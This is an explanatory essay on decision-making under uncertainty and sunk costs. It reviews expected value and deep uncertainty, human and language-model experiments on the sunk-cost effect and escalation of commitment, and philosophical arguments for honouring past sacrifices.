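# Past Decisions and Next Steps: How to Choose under Uncertainty

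## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Decision-making under uncertainty is the study of how people and organisations choose, and should choose, when they do not know what each option will lead to. Economists, statisticians, engineers and philosophers contribute to it. Their methods usually begin with a list of possible actions, a list of the ways events might turn out, and a rule for picking an action.

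Most real choices follow earlier decisions. A company deciding whether to launch a product has already paid for two years of development. A government deciding whether to finish a railway has already built half of it. A doctor choosing a treatment has a patient who did badly on the first one. Each could spend the next month working out whether the earlier decision was a good one, or working on the current choice. Economists and philosophers have long studied how much attention the past deserves, and for what purpose. Economists have a short rule for this, but whether it has exceptions is much debated.

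### "Was that right?" and "What now?"

People in this position often confuse two questions, whether the earlier decision was right and what to do now. The first is about an act that nobody can change, chosen from options that are mostly no longer available. Answering it helps to assign credit or blame, to decide whether to trust the same people again, and to teach. The second requires comparing the options that remain, using everything learnt since.

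Whether a past decision was sensible does not by itself determine what to do next. Suppose a couple buys an old house after a careful survey, and six months later finds rot in a place no surveyor could have reached. Buying was sensible, but selling may now be the best choice. Their neighbours bought on a whim with no survey, and the house happens to suit them. They should stay, even though the purchase was reckless.

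A decision can be "right" in two senses. To evaluate it *ex ante* (Latin for "from before") is to judge it by what the decider could have known when making it. To evaluate it *ex post* ("from after") is to judge it by what people know afterwards, including how it turned out. The careful couple did well ex ante and badly ex post, and their neighbours did the reverse. The ex ante standard includes what the decider could have found out, so a buyer who skipped the survey is not excused by not knowing about rot that any surveyor would have found.

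### Expected value, risk and deep uncertainty

An ex ante judgment needs a standard that does not depend on the result. The usual standard is expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 30 with a probability of one half has an expected value of ½ × 30 − 10 = +5. Half the buyers of such tickets lose 10, but buying was still a good decision for those who could afford the loss.

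Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, sets out the table behind this sum. Each row is an act, each column is a state of the world (one way that events outside the decider's control might go), and each cell holds the consequence of that act in that state. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for the states, and v for the value of a consequence, the expected value of an act *a* is

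EV(*a*) = p₁ × v(*a*, state 1) + p₂ × v(*a*, state 2) + …

Decision theorists usually use utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person, instead of money. The English economist William Stanley Jevons explains why in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) with the example of a fair £50 bet between someone who has £10,000 a year and someone who has £100 a year. Both face the same odds and sums, but the bet is bad for the poorer person because losing would reduce his utility far more than winning would increase it.

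All of this assumes that someone knows the probabilities. The American economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. He used the distinction to explain profit, which competition would tend to eliminate if businesses faced only measurable risks. John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), used examples to draw a similar distinction. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He wrote of the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead, "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as though they had done the calculation.

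Orthodox decision theory, as Helgeson describes it, assumes that a person's beliefs are detailed enough to determine one probability for each state. Anyone forced to bet on a war will reveal some odds by the bets they accept, as a defender of the theory could reply to Keynes. But those odds may have almost no basis, and two equally well-informed people may reveal very different ones.

The term *deep uncertainty* covers this trouble and more. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, apply it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

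- the model of how the main forces at work relate to one another;
- the probabilities of the important unknowns;
- the value of the possible outcomes.

This is wider than Knight's idea in two respects. Disagreement is enough to produce it, even if each party feels sure. It also extends to values. A town may have an excellent forecast of a new road's effects and still be unable to decide how to weigh quiet against faster journeys.

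Deep uncertainty makes both questions harder. Someone judging a past decision ex ante can no longer check it against an expected value, because there was no agreed way to calculate one. They can only ask whether the deciders looked for evidence, considered enough options and made sure they could reverse the decision. Someone choosing now also lacks an agreed calculation. Lempert and colleagues propose asking which actions today fit our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

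Helgeson gives a simplified example, taken from work by Brown and colleagues, about the reservoirs that supply Boston. The planners start with the existing reservoirs and a target, a 95 per cent chance of meeting the whole demand for water in any given year, rather than with a climate forecast. They work out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the present system to miss the target. Climate scientists then need to estimate only how likely those conditions are, which is a narrower question than what the weather will be like.

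### Bygones

A *sunk cost* is money or effort that somebody has already spent and that no present choice can recover. Economists' rule is to leave sunk costs out when comparing the current options.

Jevons wrote the sentence that gave the rule its name: "In commerce bygones are for ever bygones." He was attacking the doctrine that things derive their value from the labour that went into them, not advising managers. His examples were the great engineering works of his day, whose value depended on their future use. If nobody could find a use for the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, it would be worth no more than some of its materials, whatever it had cost to build. But the Atlantic telegraph cable might for a time be worth far more than its promoters had spent on it.

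Modern textbooks turn this remark about value into a rule of choice. OpenStax's *Key Concepts and Summary* states that people should disregard sunk costs when making current decisions. Macmillan's *Costs That Do Not Matter for Decision Making* explains that the decider has lost these costs whichever action comes next. To show this with algebra, let *s* be the sunk cost, *c* the cost still to come and *v* the value of the finished work. Going on leaves the decider with *v* − *c* − *s*, and stopping leaves −*s*. The difference is *v* − *c*, which does not depend on *s*. So the decider should compare only future costs and future benefits.

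Only the unrecoverable part of past spending is sunk. Macmillan mentions a business with space-themed booths, which have little value to anyone else. Economists call such equipment specific capital. Ordinary tables and chairs could be sold second-hand, and their resale price matters to an owner thinking of closing because staying open means giving it up.

Suppose a town is building a footbridge. It has spent £80,000 and needs to spend another £20,000 to finish. A half-built bridge is useless, and its parts have no resale value.

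If the finished bridge would be worth 25 to the town, the town should go on, because it would pay another 20 and gain 5. The project as a whole would still lose 75, but stopping would lose 80. If the bridge would be worth only 15, the town should stop, because it would be paying 20 to get 15.

Then an engineer looks at why the work has already cost so much. She finds that the same faults in the original estimate affect the figure for the remaining work, so she raises that figure from 20 to 30. Since the bridge is worth 25, the answer changes from continuing to stopping.

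| Value of the finished bridge | Cost still to come | Gain from going on | Whole project if finished | Whole project if stopped | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | +5 | −75 | −80 | go on |
| 15 | 20 | −5 | −85 | −80 | stop |
| 25 | 30 | −5 | −85 | −80 | stop |

The engineer did not break the rule. The 80 is still irrelevant because it appears in the result of both options. The overrun mattered because it provided information that changed a figure about the future.

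How much the overrun should change the estimate of the remaining cost depends on what caused it. If the contractor always guesses low, the next estimate is probably low too. If a freak flood washed out the foundations, the overrun may not be evidence about the remaining work. Let *p* be the probability that the remaining cost is 30 rather than 20, and suppose that the town cannot stop again part-way. The expected value of going on is then 25 − 20(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 5 − 10*p*. The town should go on if *p* is below one half and stop if it is above.

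An inquiry into the overrun helps with the present choice only if its findings could move *p* across one half. If the engineer is sure that *p* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the town can keep building without waiting for the findings. The inquiry might still be worth holding to help with the next bridge or to find out who misled the council.

### Five ways the past can bear on a choice

The past can matter now by providing evidence. It can also matter in other ways, and people who say "we have come too far to stop" may have any of these in mind.

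- The past supplies evidence. An overrun, a failed test or a string of good forecasts changes what a reasonable person should expect next.
- It fixes which options remain and what they cost. The bridge needs only 20 more because the town has already paid for the foundations. A council that sold the land on the far bank no longer has a bridge to consider.
- It leaves promises, debts and harm to repair. The council may have given a village its word, may owe the contractor for last month's work, or may have flooded a farmer's field with its earthworks.
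- It shapes what others now expect. A shopkeeper has taken a lease at the far end of the bridge. Other contractors are watching to see whether this council finishes what it starts.
- Some philosophers hold that it can matter in its own right. On their view the sacrifices already made, such as the life of a worker who died on the site, can themselves be a reason to finish the bridge, so that those sacrifices were not for nothing.

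Only the last of these conflicts with the economists' rule. Evidence changes the estimates used to compare future costs and benefits, and the remaining options are what the decision-maker compares. Other people's expectations make some options more expensive, since a council known for abandoning projects may have to pay more for its next one.

A person may feel bound by a promise even when breaking it would have no bad effects. If the council stops now, it will break a promise, so it should consider the breach when it evaluates that option. An economist who counts only money will miss this. The rule excludes only what is the same whatever one does, and the council breaks its promise only if it stops.

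Suppose two towns have identical half-built bridges, and the same evidence, remaining costs, duties and reputation at stake. One has spent 80 and the other, through better luck with its suppliers, has spent 8. The remaining dispute is whether it could be right for the first town to finish and the second to stop. Under the bygones rule, it could not. Those who defend honouring a sunk cost, which means treating past spending itself as a reason to continue, must answer that it sometimes could. In experiments, many people lean towards continuing when they have spent more, but that alone cannot show whether they are right to.

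Outside such invented cases, the five are hard to separate. A minister who refuses to cancel a railway because of the billions already spent may be honouring a sunk cost, but she may also be thinking of people in towns who planned around the line, or of how little remains to pay. The useful response is to ask her what would be different if the same half-built railway had cost half as much. If she names a changed estimate, a duty or somebody's expectations, she has a reason that the economists' rule allows.

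### Two meanings of "regret"

The word "regret" causes a confusion of its own, because it has an everyday sense and a technical one.

In ordinary speech, regret is the painful feeling that one should have chosen otherwise, or that things would have gone better if one had. It comes after the choice and exists only if someone feels it.

In decision theory, the regret of an act *a* in a state of the world *s* is the highest value that any available act would give in *s*, minus the value of *a* in *s*. In a version of the earlier bridge example, finishing the bridge costs another 20, and nobody knows whether it will be worth 25 or 15. If it is worth 25, finishing gains 5 and stopping gains nothing, so finishing has a regret of 0 and stopping has a regret of 5. If it is worth 15, finishing loses 5 and stopping loses nothing, so finishing has a regret of 5 and stopping has a regret of 0.

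A planner can calculate these numbers before choosing, without using probabilities or feeling any emotion. Some planners facing deep uncertainty do this and then pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. This rule is called minimax regret and, despite its name, is a method for choosing a next step.

The feeling of regret and the quantity often differ. A driver who hits a child despite driving with perfect care may feel terrible regret, but the quantity is zero if every other course open to him would have ended worse. An investor who picks the second-best of a thousand shares has a positive regret in the technical sense but probably feels none. The quantity is also an ex post measure, because it depends on which state occurs. Someone who takes the favourable ticket described earlier and loses has a regret of 10 but still made a good decision ex ante.

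Some economic models link the feeling of regret to the gap between what people get and what they could have had. In regret theory, which economists developed in the early 1980s, people foresee the feeling and choose partly to avoid it. The model represents the expected pain by a term that grows with the gap. Minimax regret does not depend on people feeling or behaving this way, so a planner can use it for a town whose residents will never know what the other option would have brought.

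## Sunk-cost experiments on people and language models

The bygones rule implies that two people with the same options ahead of them should choose alike, however much each has already spent. Psychologists test whether people follow this rule by giving groups the same choice but varying how much has already been spent. If people are more likely to carry on when more has been spent, the difference is called the *sunk-cost effect*. The effect is large in some hypothetical business scenarios, but tests with real money and time have often found a small effect or none.

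### Ski trips, theatre tickets and an unfinished aeroplane

Later studies still build on the ten experiments in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). Nine of them were questionnaires for college students in Ohio and Oregon. In one, students imagined that they had paid $100 for a weekend ski trip to Michigan and then $50 for a trip to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and the students could not sell or return either ticket. The $150 was gone whichever trip they took, so a student who ignored it would go to Wisconsin. But 33 of the 61 students chose Michigan.

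Students who were unsure of their own forecasts may instead have taken the higher price as a sign that Michigan had the better skiing. To test whether it matters that the money is one's own, Arkes and Blumer later ran a version in which a radio station gave the student a free trip to Michigan, worth $100, or to Wisconsin, worth $50. In this version, 44 students chose Michigan and 42 chose Wisconsin, a split close to the original one. They drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement. But if students divide in much the same way when they have paid nothing, the ski question is poor evidence that sunk costs caused the division.

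In the theatre experiment, which used real money, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 buyers of Ohio University's $15 theatre season tickets to pay full price, get $2 off or get $7 off. They left out six people who had come as couples, then counted ticket stubs for the other 54. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who got $2 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. All of them already had their tickets and could see the same plays, so the bygones rule predicts no difference.

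This is better evidence than the ski question because it measures actual theatre attendance. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences were statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The size of the discount hardly mattered, since buyers who had saved $7 went as often as those who had saved $2, despite having sunk $5 less. The three groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

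The biggest gap came from a story about an aeroplane. Students imagined running a company that had spent $10 million on a plane that ordinary radar could not detect. When the project was 90 per cent complete, a rival began selling one that was also faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last tenth of the budget anyway. Other students considered starting work on such a plane for $1 million, against the same rival, when the company had spent nothing on it, and only 10 of 60 would have gone ahead.

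Arkes and Blumer saw that a plane built for $1 million might be worse than one that cost $10 million, so they asked another group about starting a $10 million project. Again, 10 of 60 said yes. But this project needed ten times as much new money as the unfinished plane. No version of the experiment varied the amount already spent while keeping both the finished product and the remaining cost the same. People may also want to continue a project because it is nearly finished. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) reports that several researchers think their colleagues have often confused this "project completion" effect with the sunk-cost effect.

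Arkes and Blumer also asked how likely the plane was to succeed financially. Students with the unfinished project put the chance at 41 per cent on average, compared with 34 per cent for students with nothing yet spent. Past spending may therefore affect the forecast as well as the decision. Someone with an inflated forecast can carry on while believing that they are comparing only future costs and benefits. The experiment could not show whether optimism leads people to continue or whether they become optimistic to fit a decision they have already made.

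### The manager who chose the failing division

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had already studied a related behaviour. He asked 240 business students to play a manager investing a company's money. Some made the first investment themselves, while others took over after someone else had made it. Staw then told some students that the investment had gone well and others that it had gone badly, and asked them all to allocate more money.

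Students invested the most in the original choice when they had made it themselves and it had failed. Management researchers call this *escalation of commitment*, which means investing more in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it or because one chose it.

A struggling division may need more money than a thriving one, so extra funding after bad results can be reasonable. But that need doesn't depend on who made the first investment, so it cannot explain why the students who had chosen the division gave it more than those who had inherited it.

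### Why people carry on

Staw's result suggests that self-justification leads people to keep investing. According to the account in *Vicarious entrapment*, people want to think well of themselves and a failed decision threatens that, so they invest more in the hope of proving the decision right. Removing their responsibility for the first decision should then weaken this tendency, and the paper cites several studies in which it did.

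Arkes and Blumer's aeroplane story gives a rough idea of how much responsibility adds to the sunk-cost effect. When students imagined running the company, 85 per cent favoured finishing the plane. When the project belonged to another company, Acme, 37 of 58 (64 per cent) still did. Only 2 of 37 favoured starting the plane when Acme had spent nothing, so most of the effect remained when the students weren't responsible for the project.

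Another explanation comes from prospect theory, a model of choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further loss hurts less than the one before. Losing $20 is annoying, but losing another $20 after losing $1,000 is hardly noticeable. Someone who still counts sunk money as a loss will therefore find a further loss easy to bear and see a gain that recovers part of the money as large.

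Arkes and Blumer illustrate this with a story adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. Two friends have tickets to a football game when a blizzard starts. One won his ticket and the other paid for his. As a simple numerical example, suppose the pain of losing *x* is √*x*, the game is worth 3 to each friend, and sitting in the storm is as bad as losing 9.

- The friend with the free ticket gets 3 − √9 = 0 if he goes and 0 if he stays at home, so he does not mind which.
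- The other friend paid 16. If he stays at home he feels −√16 = −4. If he goes, the storm adds to a loss he already feels, and he gets 3 − √(16 + 9) = −2. He prefers to go.

Both friends face the same game and the same storm. The payment changes the second friend's choice because he has not accepted that the 16 is gone. If he had, he would be as indifferent as his friend.

According to prospect theory, people also give extra weight to certain outcomes. Cancelling a project makes its loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of rescue. Whyte (1993), in *Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, applied this account to groups as well as individuals. He used six stories about failing investments in which more money would probably deepen the loss but might reverse it. On this account, even a new manager who did not approve the original spending should feel some pull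 to continue if she thinks of it as a loss.

Arkes and Blumer thought that prospect theory described the sunk-cost effect well but did not explain why people find the loss so hard to accept. They proposed that people dislike wasting things, or appearing to. In one of their tests, students imagined having two identical ready meals in the oven, one bought for $3 and the other for $5. A guest had cancelled, so they had to eat one and throw the other away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 meal and only 2 chose the $3 one. The choice involves no gamble and no bad decision to defend, so dislike of waste explains it more naturally than loss framing or self-justification does.

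The same dislike can make people refuse a good purchase if it would make an earlier one look like a waste. In another story, a printer has just spent $200,000 when a bankrupt competitor offers him a press for $10,000. It works 50 per cent faster than the one he has, at about half the cost. When he had spent the $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. When he had spent it on a new press, only 43 of 81 said they would, although the proportional improvement was the same.

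In *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, Olivola (2018) reports eight experiments with 6,076 participants showing that people also respond to other people's sunk costs, which is hard to explain by self-justification. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People’s Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes several of the stories he used. In one, participants imagine that they are at a shared meal and feel full after a few bites of a slice of very rich cake. Either they or a friend bought the cake, for $15 at a local sale or for $60 at a bakery 45 minutes away. In this and three similar stories, participants chose the less enjoyable option more often when the sunk cost was higher, whether it was their own or someone else's.

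Dislike of waste fits Olivola's results better than social pressure does, because money is wasted whoever spent it. If people were trying not to offend a buyer who had gone to trouble, the effect should be stronger for a friend than for a stranger, and stronger when the buyer can see what happens to the cake. Olivola found that neither made a difference.

*Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste*, a preprint (a paper posted online before a journal publishes it), challenges that explanation too. It covers four experiments with 1,481 participants, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting data. In some of their stories, people can put the earlier resources to a new use, so nothing is wasted. The researchers still found an effect of other people's investments, which dislike of waste cannot explain. Respect for somebody's effort might explain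 it, as might a wish to be known as someone who does not let others down. Olivola found that being observed makes no difference, which counts against the reputation explanation, at least in stories like his.

These causes can work together. A minister who approved a railway may want to prove herself right, dread a sure loss, hate waste and sympathize with the engineers who spent ten years on it. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined studies of the many causes researchers have proposed for escalation. Roth and colleagues cite it to support the view that the sunk-cost effect is only one of those causes.

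### How large the effect is

In their own meta-analysis, Roth and colleagues statistically combined 98 measurements of the sunk-cost effect from research published between 1976 and 2013. They separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about spending more to finish a project. They found clear evidence of an effect overall, but its size depended on the kind of decision. For things already paid for, the effect weakened over time, which fits the theatre buyers' behaviour in the second half of the season. Older adults were less prone to the effect than younger ones.

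Knowing some economics did not reliably help. Arkes and Blumer had found the same when they gave the ski question to 61 economics students who had covered sunk costs in lectures that term. Twenty chose the more expensive trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. Both shares are around a third, well below the 54 per cent in the original experiment, so the size of the result varies a good deal between groups of students.

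Some studies found no sunk-cost effect. Roth and colleagues describe a large field experiment in Zambia in which Ashraf and colleagues sold households a water-purifying solution at different prices. Households that had paid more did not use more of it. In a treasure-hunting computer game, most players ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when they decided whether to keep digging there.

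Much of the evidence for the sunk-cost effect comes from asking people what they would do. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* makes this point with a version of the blizzard story. Participants predicted that they would drive through a storm but never faced that choice, and their predictions may reflect what they believe about human behaviour as much as how they would behave. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a preprint reporting two experiments on actual behaviour, describes earlier behavioural evidence as limited and inconsistent.

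Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, ran two much larger, preregistered tests of behaviour. In the first, 1,806 people paid a low, medium or high price to enter an online task that took effort. The price varied by $2, a lot for a 14-minute task. People who had paid more stayed only 1.1 minutes longer, or 0.09 standard deviations. If the times followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher-price group would outlast one from the lower-price group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if price had no effect.

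Their second test used 11,328 YouTube videos and made viewers wait 0, 5 or 10 seconds before they could skip the advertisement. Viewers who wait longer have invested more time, so under the sunk-cost effect they should watch more of the video. Overall, engagement with the videos did not change significantly. But with a 10-second wait, 28 per cent more viewers left before the video began than with no wait.

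The three economists suggest one reason earlier tests have disagreed. In their model, people judge what they pay against a reference point, so the traditional method of handing out discounts may not produce the sunk-cost effect. This concern applies to the theatre experiment, which used discounts.

The small effect found online does not establish how strong the effect is in large projects, because a person who has paid $2 more to enter a task has no career or public promise tied to it. Researchers cannot randomly assign how much a government has already spent on a railway, so the evidence about such projects comes mainly from role play and from case histories, where many other things differ. The gap between 85 and 17 per cent in the aeroplane story is not a sound estimate of how sunk costs affect real managers.

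### Tests on language models

Large language models are AI programs that generate text after training on enormous amounts of human writing. That writing reflects people's habits of reasoning, but it also includes economics textbooks and descriptions of these experiments. A model might therefore reproduce the human error or the standard advice against it. Researchers test this by putting a story in the prompt, the text the model receives, and recording its answers over many trials.

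Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's business case for OpenAI's o4-mini and ran 6,500 trials in four studies. In the first study, the model acted as a finance executive. It either put $10 million into one of two divisions or was told that a predecessor had done so. It was then given that division's results over five years and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

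| First investment made by | Result | Average given to the same division |
|---|---|---|
| the model | bad | $4.65 million |
| a predecessor | bad | $5.18 million |
| the model | good | $14.41 million |
| a predecessor | good | $14.19 million |

o4-mini moved money away from failing divisions, and slightly more when it had made the first choice itself, whereas Staw's students gave a failing division more money when they had chosen it themselves. This is good evidence that o4-mini does not show the self-justification pattern in this scenario. The experiment does not test the effect of sunk costs themselves, because $10 million had already gone into one division in every trial.

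In the second study, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment alone. When the investment had gone badly and the executive wanted to repeat it, the model did not support him in any of the 500 trials. The study's other figures are harder to interpret because Barkett and colleagues also count support for moving the money elsewhere as "escalation support".

In the third study, Barkett and colleagues had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages before deciding about an investment that had gone badly. They counted escalation in 46.2 per cent of trials (115 of 249) when one copy had the final say and the other only advised, and in 99.2 per cent (249 of 251) when the two were equals. They conclude that discussion among models may amplify a bias instead of correcting it.

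However, their numbers for this study are inconsistent, and they do not define what counts as escalation in it. They report that the average share of money going to the consumer products division was 0.462 under a hierarchy and 0.992 among equals, the same digits as the escalation rates, but 0.487 overall. Because the two groups were almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 0.73. They also state that about 68 escalations per group would be expected if hierarchy made no difference, but their own counts imply about 182. The number 68 matches the trials without escalation. In their discussion, they list this study among those in which the model decided rationally. The 99.2 per cent escalation rate among equals is weak evidence until someone has checked it against the underlying data.

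In the fourth study, o4-mini played a finance chief who had championed a now-declining division for more than twenty years. The character was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave the division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. But the options gave the character a financial reason to support the division regardless of his past decisions, and the study had no comparison group with the same pressures but no history of backing it. The study shows that a detailed role can push o4-mini towards funding a failing division, but it cannot show that past commitment was the cause.

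In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) isolated the effect of past spending more directly. He gave gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, business stories with and without a sentence about earlier investment, and compared how often it chose to continue. He also varied whether the prompt named the psychological experiment, whether the story was the textbook version or a new one, and whether the model was given an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. This gave twelve conditions with 160 responses each. Adding the investment sentence changed the continuation rate by exactly zero in nine conditions and by at most two percentage points in the other three. Bose uses about 35 points as the typical human effect.

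Naming the experiment had a large effect elsewhere in his research. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, where the other participants all give an obviously wrong answer, gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt presented a routine task. When the prompt named Asch's experiment and used his original line-judging task, the model followed them in 83 per cent of trials. The model could evidently reproduce a well-known human error when cued, but it did not do so for sunk costs.

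Bose's prompts made the right answer very easy, though, because they stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. Adding a sentence about past spending could do little to change the model's answer. The aeroplane story also made the rival's advantage plain, but the students had to work out for themselves that they should stop. Bose's result shows that gpt-oss-120B ignores sunk costs when the prompt spells out the case for stopping. We don't yet know how it would choose in a doubtful case, where people most need advice.

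He notes that Pagliaro (2026) tested eight models on eleven biases and also found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B but scored sunk cost together with three other judgment biases, so their figures do not show how much each contributed. Prompts designed to counter the biases lowered accuracy on the combined group by about 4 per cent, so a warning in the prompt is not a dependable remedy.

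Much of the apparent disagreement between Barkett and Bose comes from their designs. Both found little or no tendency to continue a failing project when a single model made the decision without a high-pressure role. Barkett and colleagues found high rates of continuing when they added a second model or a personal stake, but Bose's sunk-cost tests included neither. To find out whether past spending matters in those settings, a researcher would have to present the same pair of models, or the same model playing an anxious finance chief, with two divisions that were failing equally badly, only one of which had already received money.

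## Unfinished projects: philosophers who defend honouring past costs

Economists usually think it is a mistake to carry on because of what one has already spent. Several philosophers disagree, and their most persuasive cases involve sacrifice rather than money. Scholars of argument call this reasoning the "argument from waste", a name Walton uses in the title of *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste*. The argument is that people have already given a great deal to something, and stopping now would waste what they gave.

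Suppose a charity is building a road over a mountain pass to a valley without a hospital. A rockfall has killed four volunteers. The road is now half built, and the charity has enough money either to finish it or to buy an air ambulance. Its engineers expect the road to save 20 lives and the ambulance to save 21, after subtracting any further deaths during the work. The people of the valley like both plans equally, and the charity has promised neither. If nobody had died, the trustees would buy the ambulance. But one of them says that if they abandon the road, the four volunteers will have died for nothing.

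Under the bygones rule, which leaves out whatever is the same under every option, the trustees should buy the ambulance. Philosophers who would let them finish the road give very different reasons. Some of those reasons would also permit the trustees to continue a road that had almost no chance of opening.

### A ticket bought in advance

The American philosopher Robert Nozick defended the tendency to honour sunk costs in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, explains his idea with a concert. On Friday you think you should go to a concert on Saturday, but you expect to be tempted to stay at home. If you know you hate to waste a ticket, you can buy one now to make yourself more likely to go. You can also show the ticket to a friend who doubts you, and if she knows your habits, she has good reason to believe you. Marginal Revolution's *When is it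 rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), an economics blog post, attributes a further point to Nozick, that people who know they will follow through are more careful about what they start.

The argument has three premises:

1. People often know in advance that they will be tempted to abandon something they ought to finish.
2. Someone who tends to honour sunk costs can guard against this by paying early, and others can then rely on them.
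3. It is valuable to be able to do these things.

So it can be rational to have the tendency.

Such a tendency could have helped the charity at the start, because volunteers are more willing to spend a summer on the pass if they know the charity does not drop projects at the first setback. But the trustees are now choosing between a road and an ambulance, with no temptation to resist, and the ambulance would save one more person. All three premises can be true even if finishing the road is the worse choice.

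Doody (2020) reports in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* that Steele (1996) criticised Nozick largely because his reason for honouring sunk costs is "state-given", which means it comes from the benefits of being in a certain state of mind. An "object-given" reason comes from the thing wanted. If an eccentric offered you a fortune for wanting to poke yourself in the eye, you would have a reason to want to, but the poke would be no more worth having. Similarly, being someone who honours sunk costs may benefit you even if no sunk cost is ever a good reason to continue.

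Nozick's defenders could reply that a tendency people could switch off whenever it became inconvenient would bind nobody. That is true, but the same inflexibility makes the tendency dangerous. In *Sunk Costs*, Brian Weatherson (2004) compares it to a tactic in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window may frighten the other into swerving, but he is in serious trouble if circumstances change. So is a charity that cannot stop itself from finishing roads.

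Finishing this road might also persuade more volunteers to join future projects, which would be an ordinary future benefit. If the extra volunteers would save two more people, the road's total would rise to 22, and the bygones rule would favour finishing it.

### Making a sacrifice count

Thomas Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) defends continuing as well as the tendency behind it. Nobody can now prevent the rockfall, but the trustees' choice will determine whether the four volunteers' work helps anyone to reach a hospital.

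In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Antti Kauppinen illustrates this kind of dependence with an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. Someone who recorded every event of 1618 as it happened could not have known that the Thirty Years War was beginning, because that depended on what came later. Later events can affect what is true of earlier ones without causing any change in them.

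Kelly uses "redeem" for an act that prevents past efforts from having been in vain. His argument runs as follows:

1. A later act can determine whether an earlier sacrifice helped to bring about something valuable.
2. It can be reasonable to want other people's sacrifices to have done so.
3. Sometimes the only way to achieve this is to finish what they began.

It can be reasonable to finish a project because of what others sacrificed for it, even when another option would produce a slightly better result.

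The blogger wchoi11 (2020) writes in *sunk cost fallacy* that Kelly imagines someone who can foresee the result of every option. This person does not need past costs as evidence, but would still need to know who had sacrificed what in order to tell which options would redeem those sacrifices.

In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Kelly requires the sacrifices to help cause the good result. The ambulance would get sick people to hospital, as the volunteers wanted, but their work on the pass would have played no part in that, so on this view only the road redeems their deaths. This requirement may be too strict, because if the volunteers cared more about the valley than about their own contribution to it, they might have wanted the charity to choose whichever option saved more people.

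Kelly does little to show that the wish to redeem sacrifices is reasonable. As wchoi11 reports, he holds that no preference is irrational in itself and sees no reason to make an exception for this one. But by that reasoning, a householder's wish to burn down his house so as not to waste his fire insurance would not be irrational in itself either. Kelly's appeal to "respect for agents and their projects" is more promising, because it suggests what could make redemption worth wanting.

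Respect must also have limits. Weatherson wants a fuller theory of which past actions deserve redeeming. His example is the Boston Red Sox baseball team, which kept using a player with a $5 million salary long after he had stopped hitting well. Nobody owes it to the club's managers to redeem that contract. The four volunteers have a much stronger claim, but the charity has also spent money on bulldozers and consultants, and it is unclear whether that spending counts as a "sacrifice" in Kelly's sense.

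### Is redemption a sunk cost at all?

An economist could accept this argument and deny that it conflicts with the bygones rule, because redeeming the sacrifice is one more benefit of finishing and the sunk cost still makes no difference. Let *r* be the value of redeeming it. Since the road and the ambulance would use the same money, the trustees should finish the road if 20 + *r* is greater than 21, that is, if redeeming four deaths is worth more than saving one more person.

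Callahan (2013), in *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs*, points out that if economists can find a forward-looking description of every reasonable choice, their rule changes from advice to ignore sunk costs into a principle that sunk costs logically cannot enter into a decision.

Kelly makes a similar point with a dilemma, which wchoi11 sets out. On a wide definition, people honour sunk costs whenever an earlier investment makes them more likely to continue. This includes continuing in order to redeem a past sacrifice, so honouring sunk costs is not always irrational. A narrow definition excludes anyone who has an independent preference for finishing what has been started. The rule against honouring sunk costs is then much easier to defend, but it no longer applies to standard examples, such as the argument that the United States should have stayed in Vietnam because of the soldiers who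 had already died there.

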